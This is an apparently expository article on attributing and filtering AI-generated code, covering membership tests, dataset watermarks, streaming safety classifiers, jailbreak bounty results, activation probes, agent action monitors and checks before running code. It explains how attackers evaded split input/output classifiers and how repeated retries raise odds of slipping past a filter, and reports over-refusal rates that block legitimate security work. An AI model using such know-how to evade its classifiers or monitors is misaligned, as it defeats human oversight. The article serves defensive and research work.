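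These results are for English text. Influence may be even harder to estimate for code, because code contains so many copies and near-copies. For now, influence scores seem useful for finding files to inspect, but too unreliable for deciding whom to pay or blame.

### When influence and resemblance disagree

Suppose the training data contains 200 identical copies of `mean_positive`, and the model reproduces the function exactly. Source matching gives every copy a perfect score. But removing any one copy leaves 199 others, so each copy's influence is close to zero, even if the model learned the function entirely from those 200 files.

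Now suppose another file contains no similar function but has hundreds of lines ending in `if n else 0` to avoid dividing by zero. That file could influence the last line of `mean_positive` more than any single copy does, although no plagiarism detector would connect the two.

Sindlinger and colleagues found something similar with facts the model knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Among the ten most influential sentences for the Wikipedia model, only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. One would expect the most influential sentences to mention both.

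A sensible way to handle the 200 copies is to find them by source matching, then estimate the effect of removing them all together. Even a reliable estimate would not settle a licence dispute, because a file can strongly affect a model's behaviour without any of the file's text appearing in the output.

### Testing whether a model has seen a file

Influence functions require access to the model's weights and training data. An outsider who suspects that a model with undisclosed training data was trained on a particular project usually has neither. Inclusion tests, which researchers call membership inference, look for signs in the model's behaviour that a file was in its training data.

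TraWiC, a method for code by Majdinasab and colleagues, hides one element of a file at a time, such as a variable or function name, a comment or a piece of quoted text, and asks the model to fill the gap. Names must match exactly, while comments and quoted text need only be similar. A classifier then uses the number of matches to decide whether the file was in the training data. In `mean_positive`, reproducing the comment "average of the readings above zero" would be stronger evidence than guessing `count`, which would prove little.

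The table shows TraWiC's results for three models.

| Model and unit tested | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, single files | 89% | 28% |
| Llama 2, single files | 84% | 18% |
| Mistral, single files | 88% | 15% |
| SantaCoder, whole projects, most sensitive setting | 99% | 97% |

At the setting that gives the 99% in the last row, TraWiC also flags 97% of the projects that were not in the model's training data, so it flags almost every project whether or not the model was trained on it.

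TraWiC was 84% accurate overall at identifying whether files had been in SantaCoder's training data. About 70% of the test files had been, so answering yes every time would have been 70% accurate. If only a tenth of the files had been in the training data, about three in four of TraWiC's flags would have been wrong.

Majdinasab and colleagues got their results for Llama 2 and Mistral after training both models further on the test code, in three passes. Real training data may leave a fainter trace. The classifier also learned from files already known to be in or out of the training data, and nobody outside the company has such files for a model whose training data is undisclosed. When the researchers simulated changes to nearly all names and comments, accuracy on SantaCoder fell to 51%.

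Other tests use the probabilities a model assigns to each token, on the theory that it assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) improved this approach for Python by ignoring tokens that the grammar requires, such as closing brackets, but the AUROC was still only about 0.6. The method missed between 66% and 87% of the training functions longer than 55 tokens but few of the shorter ones. The functions in the training data averaged 14 lines and the others 25, so the method may partly have been sorting functions by length.

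Shi and colleagues matched the two groups more carefully. They compared 18 tests on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, using several kinds of text, including code. The best tests averaged an AUROC of 0.68. When the two groups differed in ways unrelated to training, scores changed by as much as 0.42, so a test can appear to work very well on a badly chosen sample.

### One file or a whole collection

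A test can also fail because there is little to find. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training and inserted one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs. They could then compare the result with the official model, which was trained on the same data except for the passages these documents replaced.

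Even with this near-perfect comparison, the main test caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had been trained on once, at a false positive rate of 1%. Without a comparison model, tests were barely better than guessing. Detection improved with repetition, and the test caught most research papers once the model had been trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. Widely copied code may therefore be easier to detect, unless the developer removed the duplicates.

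Training on the inserted documents also made similar ones more probable. Adding papers from the research site arXiv to the training data raised the probability of arXiv papers outside it by more than the difference between an inserted paper and its held-out partner. A model can therefore assign high probability to a file it was never trained on because it was trained on similar ones.

Collections are much easier to test than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues' method had an 80% chance of detecting the inserted documents, at a false positive rate of 5%. A company that wants the option of running such a test could keep some comparable files private when it publishes a project. It would also need a model trained in nearly the same way without the project, which is hard to obtain when the model's developer keeps its methods secret. Using an earlier published checkpoint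 of the same model instead raised the number of pairs needed from 13 to 87.

### Marks planted in a dataset

A dataset's owner can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a pattern in the code before publishing it. The aim is to teach the pattern to any model that trains on the data, so it differs from the watermarks that a model adds to its output.

*PuzzleMark* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plants the pattern in variable names. In some of the functions that use a variable called `key`, it renames another variable by joining `key` to the next name in the code. If that name is `iterator`, the new name is `key_iterator`. The program still works, and the names look fairly ordinary. In a small study, reviewers who knew the code contained some kind of mark flagged at most 32% of the marked functions.

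The owner can test a suspected model using only its output. The owner gives the model unfinished functions that contain `key` followed by a meaningless name, `unknown_token`, and counts how often the model writes `key_unknown_token`, then repeats the test without `key`. Comparing the two counts with Fisher's exact test, a standard statistical method, gives a p-value.

Huang and colleagues further trained three small code models on marked and unmarked collections of Python and Java code. They detected the mark in all 18 tests of models trained on marked code, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, and in none of the 18 tests of models not trained on it. The evidence that false alarms are rare is weaker, because 18 tests without one are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%.

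The mark works less well for a single small project. In a project with about 100 suitable functions, the researchers detected only one of three versions of the mark, with a p-value of 0.029. That is weak evidence, since three tests at a 5% false positive rate have about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. In projects with about 400 and 1,000 suitable functions, they detected all three versions.

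Dilution is a bigger concern. Five of six versions of the mark survived when only 0.1% of the training functions carried it. Huang and colleagues argue that a thief would struggle to collect enough clean code to dilute the mark further. That may be true of someone retraining a small model, but The Stack alone has about 107 million Python files. One percent of the experiment's Python collection is about 4,100 functions, which would be less than 0.004% of a dataset that size. Survival at 0.1% doesn't show that the mark would still work at that much lower level.

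A thief could also rename every variable in the dataset, though this would remove information that makes code useful for training. Finding just the marked functions is difficult. The best detector found fewer than a third of the functions marked by PuzzleMark, but nearly all of those marked by either of two older methods.

A clear positive result is good evidence that the model learned from the marked code, because few programmers would write `key_unknown_token` by chance. The developer may still have obtained the code innocently, for instance from someone else's dataset that included an unlabelled copy. The result also applies only to the collection as a whole, so it cannot show that a particular function in the model's output came from that collection.

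## Stopping harmful output while the model is writing

Output filters are meant to detect dangerous code, which watermarks and source searches do not do. A streaming filter can stop an answer partway through. It is often a second language model, smaller than the one it monitors. Developers train it to recognise whatever a written policy forbids.

### Writing the policy and the training examples

Anthropic has described its method in unusual detail in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The policy, which the researchers call a constitution, lists in ordinary language what the model may and may not help with. In their chemical weapons example, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The researchers consider the allowed list essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

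Harmful output is harder to define for code, because a security tester and a criminal may want the same program. Anthropic's cybersecurity policy for its model Claude Fable 5 has four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a security flaw.

| Category | Examples | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware | Block |
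| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, though the safety margin causes some false alarms |

Sharma and colleagues turn the written policy into training examples as follows:

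1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover both lists, then answers them.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. The software translates and rephrases the examples, and combines some with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.
4. A language model invents further attacks.
5. The developers add a large pool of ordinary, harmless requests and answers.

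When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the lists and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand. The filter's quality depends on how varied the examples are. In tests, the filter generally improved with more training data, more kinds of rewriting and larger classifiers.

A simpler option is to train the main model to refuse. Sharma and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, but the training did not generalize reliably, for instance from text to code.

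### Scoring an unfinished answer

The system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request, and the output classifier reads the answer as it grows. During training, each complete answer has a label y, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. After every token t, the output classifier estimates the probability pₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. Training reduces

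L = λ·L_text + Σₜ loss(y, pₜ)

where loss(y, pₜ) is −ln pₜ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. L_text measures how well the classifier still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets how much that counts.

Suppose that a model is writing a program that steals passwords. The scores might rise like this (the numbers are invented):

| Written so far | Score |
|---|---|
| A function that lists files | 0.03 |
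| A loop that opens each file | 0.08 |
| A search for saved passwords | 0.55 |
| Code that sends the results to another computer | 0.94 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the filter stops the answer at the last step. The first two steps could equally be part of a backup program, and the third could be part of a security check.

The filter can stop the output at any token, and one high score is enough to trigger it, so a harmless answer of 600 tokens gives it 600 chances to raise a false alarm. Training therefore shifts gradually from using the score at each token to using the highest score so far, which better matches how the filter will work in practice.

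Labelling only complete answers can also mislead the classifier about harmless code. If two training answers begin with the same file-listing function and only one goes on to steal passwords, the classifier's best estimate of the probability of harm for the shared opening is 0.5, even though the opening is harmless. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) addresses this with a dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers labelled token by token. These labels give the classifier better information about where the harm begins, but they take more work to produce.

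### Whole-answer, buffered and streaming checks

A company can check the whole answer before showing any of it, hold back the latest part in a buffer, or show each token immediately. The table compares these options for an answer of 607 tokens, the average in a sample of Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues used to estimate costs. It assumes the model writes 50 tokens a second, the harmful part starts after token 200, and the score crosses the threshold at token 240.

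| Method | Delay before text appears | What the user has seen when the answer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | About 12 seconds | Nothing |
| Buffer of 50 tokens | 1 second | 190 tokens, none harmful |
| Buffer of 20 tokens | 0.4 seconds | 220 tokens, 20 of them harmful |
| Streaming | Almost none | 240 tokens, 40 of them harmful |

A buffer keeps harmful text from reaching the user only if it is longer than the filter's delay in recognising harm, which was 40 tokens here. That delay varies from answer to answer, so no short buffer is completely safe. A company could also show the text immediately and delete it if a later check finds harm, but the user may already have copied it.

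Stopping early also saves computation. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks an answer after every sentence. Compared with checking only the finished answer, it saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe answer across five test sets. Code has few sentences, so a similar filter for programs would probably need to check after each statement or function.

How much a leak matters depends on what it contains. Forty tokens from the middle of a long program will rarely run on their own, but they could include the one detail that the user was missing. If a coding agent is going to run the program, its software can wait for a check of the finished code before running it.

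### The Constitutional Classifiers study

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject. With those answers, a person without expertise could follow a long and dangerous process from start to finish.

They first built a prototype in which classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded the same model. They invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws. About 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

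A language model graded each answer against a checklist based on answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as that model's answers did on average. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs adjusted with participants' own reports.

None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, although nine passed more than six. When passing required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report passed more than five questions, and no participant passed more than six across all their reports. Some of the highest-scoring answers were long and rambling and happened to cover many items on the checklist, so they may have been less useful than their scores suggest.

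One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later mentioned one universal jailbreak from a rewards programme, which may have come from a later round of testing.

The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then made a practical version focused on chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much longer allowed list and new thresholds. They tested it with automated attacks, including kinds it had not been trained on.

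| Attacks | Success without classifiers | Success with both classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of the human attacks, prototype | 14% | 0.5% |
| Automated attacks, practical version | 86% | 4.4% |

The input classifier alone reduced the success rate of the human attacks to 2%. The two starting rates differ so much partly because the automated set included only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. Many of the human prompts changed the original question so much that even such a model gave no useful answer.

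The practical version refused about 19 more of 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38%), and the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. It also used an estimated 23.7% more compute. The average conversation in the estimate had about 19,300 tokens of input, so processing the input accounted for nearly all of the added compute. The estimate assumed that the output classifier scored each answer after it was finished, rather than while it was being written.

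These results are impressive, but the prototype that people spent thousands of hours attacking refused too many requests to be practical. The version with an acceptable refusal rate was tested only against automated attacks.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the practical version stopped answers early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 outputs from the automated attacks. Where only the output classifier had flagged an answer, they cut it at the token where the score crossed the threshold and asked a language model whether the text up to that point was already harmful. The model judged it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

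The leak rate among answers that the output classifier stopped must have been higher than 1.17%, because the total includes attempts that the input classifier blocked before the model wrote anything. The test also assumed that the text stops immediately, but the prototype's 128-token error shows that this is not guaranteed.

Sharma and colleagues argue that some leaks are tolerable when an attacker needs many correct answers in a row. In their simplified calculation, a detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a partial answer gives 50%. If an attacker gets detailed answers 60% of the time and partial ones otherwise, the average chance per step is

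0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

The chance of completing 50 steps is then about 36,000 times lower than with detailed answers at every step. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker cannot recover from a mistake. The argument is weaker for code, because a programmer can run a faulty program, read the error message and try again.

### Checking the request and the answer together

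In the original design, the input classifier does not see the answer, and the output classifier does not see the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers can exploit this gap either by hiding a harmful request within an innocent-looking prompt or by disguising the answer. Such attacks often make the model less capable. On a test of PhD-level science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%.

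Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It takes 50% more compute to run than the older pair, so they added a lighter classifier in front of it. This first classifier reads all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the more accurate exchange classifier. Its threshold can be low because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The table compares these systems and a later production system that replaces the low-compute classifier with one that takes the model's internal activity as input. A "serious jailbreak" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

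| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the counts of serious jailbreaks are too small to rank the newer systems. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce fewer than two on average, so finding one against the production system is weak evidence that it is better. Even the exchange classifier's advantage over the older pair could be due to chance. At the older pair's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four jailbreaks on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

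The time attackers needed gives some further evidence. Four universal jailbreaks against the older pair took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody in the rewards programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system without finding one.

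Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% improvement on the original 0.38%. The new design seems to account for only part of this improvement, since the table lists a rate of 0.073% for Anthropic's newer version of the old design. Different training, policies or thresholds probably explain much of the rest.

### Reading the model's activations

The production system's first stage is a linear probe. At every token, a language model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

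p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

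The probe is trained on its average score over 16 tokens, taken before σ converts it to a probability. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, which gives a probability of 20%. The score of 8 alone would give a probability above 99.9%. In use, a running average also dampens isolated high scores, although it may take a few extra tokens to react to real harm.

The training method also accounts for harmful answers that begin harmlessly. Each position's weight is proportional to e^z, where z is the averaged score at that position. If the opening scores −2 and a later passage scores 3, the opening has less than 1% of their combined weight, so the probe can learn that the opening is harmless with little penalty. In a harmless answer, the same rule puts most of the weight on any high score, which strongly discourages false alarms.

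On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe let around 1.4% of attacks succeed. This nearly matched a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

In the production system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. The final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the classifier's. Anthropic estimates that this adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

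Only someone with access to the model's activations can use a probe, so a company that builds a coding tool on another company's model can usually filter only the text. Developers also have to train a new probe for each model, because the same pattern of activations can mean different things in different models.

### Filters on leading models in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that classifiers read the activations of Sol and Terra, two of the three GPT-5.6 models, while text streams to the user. If something looks suspicious, the classifiers can briefly pause the text while a separate check examines it. The text resumes if the check finds nothing harmful, so most users should notice no delay.

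Another two-stage filter covers all conversations with GPT-5.6. A fast classifier passes messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a reasoning model, which compares them with OpenAI's policy. On deliberately difficult examples, the system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. These are true positive rates, so they do not show how often a block is wrong.

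Outside testers had more success against GPT-5.6 than one might expect from these figures. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. The institute had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact policy and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

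OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same filters on a model that is much better at refusing harmful requests by itself. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that the testing organisation SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI's own searches found some new ones, which it then addressed.

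These safeguards can block much legitimate security work. Defenders write test exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under ordinary settings, compared with 92% under the settings for approved users of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme.

Anthropic takes a similar approach with Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of a model it also released as Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, and a larger cybersecurity safety margin than earlier models. Anthropic says Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, keeps most of the same limits but allows some searching for vulnerabilities.

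Astra also has a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself, such as destructive changes the user did not request. The monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, but it runs while the model works and does not approve each step in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

### What happens after a stop

The simplest response is to end the answer and tell the user that a safety filter stopped it. A specific explanation helps an honest user rephrase the request, but it also helps an attacker learn what the filter detects.

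Many false alarms happen on work that a less capable model could do safely. When one of Fable 5's biology classifiers flags a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 5, which has less knowledge of dangerous biology, and tells the user. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added an option in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A programmer whose harmless request was blocked may still get a usable answer this way.

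Retrying on the same model is riskier, because sampling can produce a different answer each time. If a filter catches 95% of harmful answers and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer through. A filter therefore works much better if the company also keeps records and notices repeated attempts.

Stopping an agent is more complicated than stopping a chat answer, because the agent may already have edited files in a project. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In other products, such as the programming interface (API) that businesses use, the task ends. Business customers can have their security teams alerted. A detailed explanation is not always available because of OpenAI's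 privacy commitments, which include keeping no data for some customers.

When an account triggers enough warnings, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes manually. The company can then increase monitoring, apply stricter filters, ask the user to apply for approved access, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI admits that this approach is imprecise, since defenders and attackers often make similar requests. A business that serves many people through one API account can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

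## Checking generated code before it is saved or run

A streaming filter checks whether answers break the provider's policy, but a lot of dangerous code doesn't. A programmer can ask for something harmless and get a program that lets intruders in, publishes a password or deletes the wrong folder. Once the code is finished, software can analyse it, look up the packages it names and run it in a sandbox.

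### Four dangers that need different checks

| Danger | Example | Check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Code meant to cause harm | Ransomware | Misuse classifier |
| Ordinary code with a security flaw | A search box that lets visitors read a shop's whole database | Static analysis |
| Exposed passwords or keys | A cloud service key typed into the program | Secret scanning |
| Destructive commands and bad packages | Deleting a folder, or installing a package that does not exist or that an attacker controls | Permission rule, package verification, isolated trial run |

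One filter cannot do all of these checks, because they need different information. A misuse classifier assesses what the code is for. Static analysis examines code without running it, regardless of the program's purpose, often by tracing data from where it enters the program to where it could do damage. A secret scanner searches for text that resembles a key. Verifying a package requires checking the registry that distributes it, since an import line looks the same whether or not the package exists. Assessing the danger of a delete command requires knowing what is in the folder it targets.

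The right response also depends on the problem. A provider should refuse to write ransomware, but a flaw in a useful program needs fixing, an exposed key needs replacing, and a delete command may only need the user's approval.

### One script, several checks

Suppose that Ada asks a coding agent for a script that backs up a folder and then frees the disk space. The agent writes this:

```python
import os, shutil
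import examplecloud_upload

API_KEY = "exk_9fT2..."  # shortened here

def back_up(folder, name):
    archive = "/tmp/" + name + ".tgz"
    os.system("tar -czf " + archive + " " + folder)
    examplecloud_upload.send(archive, API_KEY)
    shutil.rmtree(folder)
```

The `os.system` line uses the computer's command shell to compress the folder, and `shutil.rmtree` deletes the folder and everything in it. We assume that the key is real and that the model invented the package `examplecloud_upload`.

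A misuse classifier should allow the script, because a backup is an ordinary request. It might wrongly flag it, since some extortionists also copy files to another computer and delete the originals. Either way, it would not report the script's faults.

A static analyser should flag that `name` and `folder` go straight into a shell command. If either value comes from a web form, a visitor could add a second command and the computer would run it. If only Ada types them, the warning is correct but hardly matters. The analyser often can't determine where the values come from. Nothing in the code would make it flag the package.

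A secret scanner easily finds a provider's key if it has a rule for the prefix those keys start with, such as `exk_`. Without that rule, it may still flag the key as a random-looking string. It would probably miss a password such as `backup2026`, and it might flag a harmless file hash or a sample key from a tutorial.

A package check can detect that a package doesn't exist by looking it up in PyPI, Python's public package registry. The check has to come before installation, because installing a package can itself run its author's code. If an attacker has registered the name, a check that only tests whether the package exists will approve it.

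A permission rule could require Ada's approval before the agent deletes anything outside its working folder. But if the rule is applied only to the agent's commands, it won't catch deletions made by a script, because the command `python backup.py` doesn't mention deletion. The operating system has to enforce the rule while the script runs.

A trial run in an isolated environment would fail at once on the missing package. With a stand-in for the package and a small sample folder, the script would work, but its worst fault would stay hidden. `os.system` does not stop the script when compression fails. If the disk is full, the script may upload an incomplete archive and then delete the only good copy. To find this fault in a trial, someone would have to make the compression fail on purpose.

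### How often current models write insecure code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in Java, C, C++, JavaScript, Python, PHP and Go code. An agent writes a function, a file or a larger part of a project from a specification that doesn't mention security. Hidden tests check whether the code works, then attack the running program. Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but their code both worked and withstood the attacks in only 16.4% to 25.1% of them. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score.

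Models did much better in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 models on 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, with 100 answers per task. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed a security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.6 Sol was run on both tests, and in the one by Wu and colleagues about 64% of its answers worked but were insecure. The gap between the two results may exist because Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects. The length of the code probably doesn't explain it, because the agents' code was no less secure on larger tasks than on smaller ones. Neither figure measures the share of everyday code that is insecure, since every task in both tests has a place where a known flaw could occur.

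Newer versions are not always safer. The share of working but insecure programs, calculated from the results of Santos de Moura and colleagues, fell from about 30% for GPT-4o to 10% for GPT-5 in 2025, then rose to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google's flagship models, it fell from 31% to 24%, then rose to 28%. Part of the reason is that newer models produce more programs that work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs were both working and secure about 66% of the time, compared with 38% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But some old flaws returned, and GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 worst categories. A company should therefore repeat its security checks whenever it changes models.

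Other tests found many flaws. In BaxBench, a 2025 test that Santos de Moura and colleagues cite, models wrote complete back ends (the part of an application that runs on a server), and attacks succeeded against around half of those that worked. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, writing secure code in 68% of cases, and six models scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode sells code scanning, so it benefits from alarming figures.

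Results for a single type of flaw can vary widely between studies. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run code in other visitors' browsers. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports that models prevented it only 15% of the time. Santos de Moura and colleagues found no such flaws in the working programs written by OpenAI's newest flagship model. The two studies used different tasks, and Veracode's figure covers several models.

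Wu and colleagues found that agents were best at preventing memory errors, producing working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts. For flaws that reveal private information, the figure was 0.7%. Careful programmers routinely check the bounds of a list, but someone has to decide which data a page may show. If the specification doesn't mark salaries as confidential, neither an agent nor a static analyser can determine that a page shouldn't show them.

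A better library can prevent some of these flaws without a scanner. When programs had to verify a signed login token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library does not read a token unless the programmer names the signature algorithm to accept.

A model's flaws may also follow a pattern. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) builds a table that links an application's visible features to the hidden flaws a particular model tends to introduce when it writes those features. An attacker who knows which model wrote an application could use the table to guess its weaknesses without reading the code. A company could use the same table to write scanner rules for the model its programmers use.

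### What scanners and package checks catch

Static analysers vary too much for a single detection rate to describe them. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite two older results. On SecurityEval, a 2022 set of tests, the analyser CodeQL found the flaw being tested for in 18.5% of GitHub Copilot's programs, while people found it in 73.8%, so CodeQL caught about a quarter of the flawed programs. The detector built for CyberSecEval, a 2023 set, caught 79% of the flaws that people had labelled. If these rates held for GPT-5.6 Sol's short programs, scanning would reduce the number of working but insecure programs from 13 in 100 to about 10 with CodeQL or about 3 with the CyberSecEval detector.

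Neither rate includes false alarms. Suppose a scanner catches 79% of insecure programs and flags 10% of secure ones (the 10% is invented). Among 100 programs, 13 of them insecure, it would raise about 10 correct alarms and 9 false ones.

Scanners that match patterns in the text can also be misled by comments. Wu and colleagues found that some tests in an existing security collection could be passed by including particular comments in the program. Attacking the running program avoids this problem, and a successful attack shows that the flaw is real. But someone has to write each attack and get the program running, which is too much work to do for every small script.

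In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Attackers can register such names and wait for someone to install them. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had previously hosted malware.

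An earlier version of the study used a simpler check based on old package lists. It also treated the names in Python import lines as package names, although the two can differ. For example, `import yaml` needs the PyYAML package. The check flagged 1,394 of Claude Haiku 4.5's roughly 30,000 package mentions, but 189 of those were correct imports and 51 were packages that already existed. These 240 false alarms give a false positive rate of only about 0.8%, yet they made up about one in six flags.

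Checking that a package exists isn't enough, either. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the package names they made up already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Churilov counted only names that nobody had registered when the model produced them, so the two studies measure different things. A better check also covers a package's age, download numbers and any malware reports, though a new, legitimate package may then look suspicious. A company can avoid much of the guesswork by allowing only approved packages in fixed versions.

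### Before display, before saving or before running

Stopping code before display makes most sense for malware, because a reader can copy displayed code even if the tool never saves it. Showing code that contains a flaw or names an invented package usually does no harm, and the programmer may spot the problem. Early checks also have less code to analyse. If a function is only half written, an analyser cannot trace where its data ends up.

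Before a file is saved, a tool can examine all of it together with the rest of the project, so this is a good point for static analysis and secret scanning. Checking before saving matters most for keys, because once a key is in a Git commit, deleting it from the file leaves it in the project's history, and the owner has to replace the key. Saving can also have immediate effects, because some software restarts a website or copies files to other computers whenever a file changes.

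The tool should check packages and permissions immediately before execution, even if it has already done so. Someone may have registered the package or put new files in the folder since the last check. Installing packages, building a project and running its tests all count as execution, because each can run code that nobody has reviewed.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Codex has an auto-review mode that evaluates actions needing extra permissions before they run, and can block those that seem likely to be destructive. Ordinary actions inside the isolated environment, or sandbox, run without this review, so the sandbox must contain any damage they cause. For security work, OpenAI recommends using sandboxes with no access to sensitive production systems or the open internet, and testing their boundaries regularly.

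### Undoing a half-finished change

Suppose an agent is renaming a function in twelve files and a filter stops it after seven. The project no longer works, although none of the edits was dangerous. The safest default is to restore the project to its state before the task.

This is easy only if the tool has prepared for it. Before the first edit, it should save a checkpoint that includes any work the user hasn't yet committed. Alternatively, it can give the agent a separate copy of the project and merge the changes once they pass every check. After a stop, the tool should:

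1. End any programs that the agent started, so that they cannot keep changing files.
2. Look for files that the user has edited since the agent last touched them, and ask before changing those.
3. Restore the other files from the checkpoint and remove the ones that the agent created.
4. Run the project's tests and show the user what it restored.

The command `git reset --hard` is not a safe way to restore the files, because it also discards the user's own uncommitted changes. The tool's ordinary software should restore them, since new commands from the model could contain new mistakes or trigger the filter again.

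Restoring files does not reverse effects elsewhere. If Ada's script has uploaded an archive, someone has to delete it from the cloud service. If a malicious package has run, removing it isn't enough, because it may already have copied passwords or altered other programs. Database changes are easier to reverse, since a program can group several into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all.

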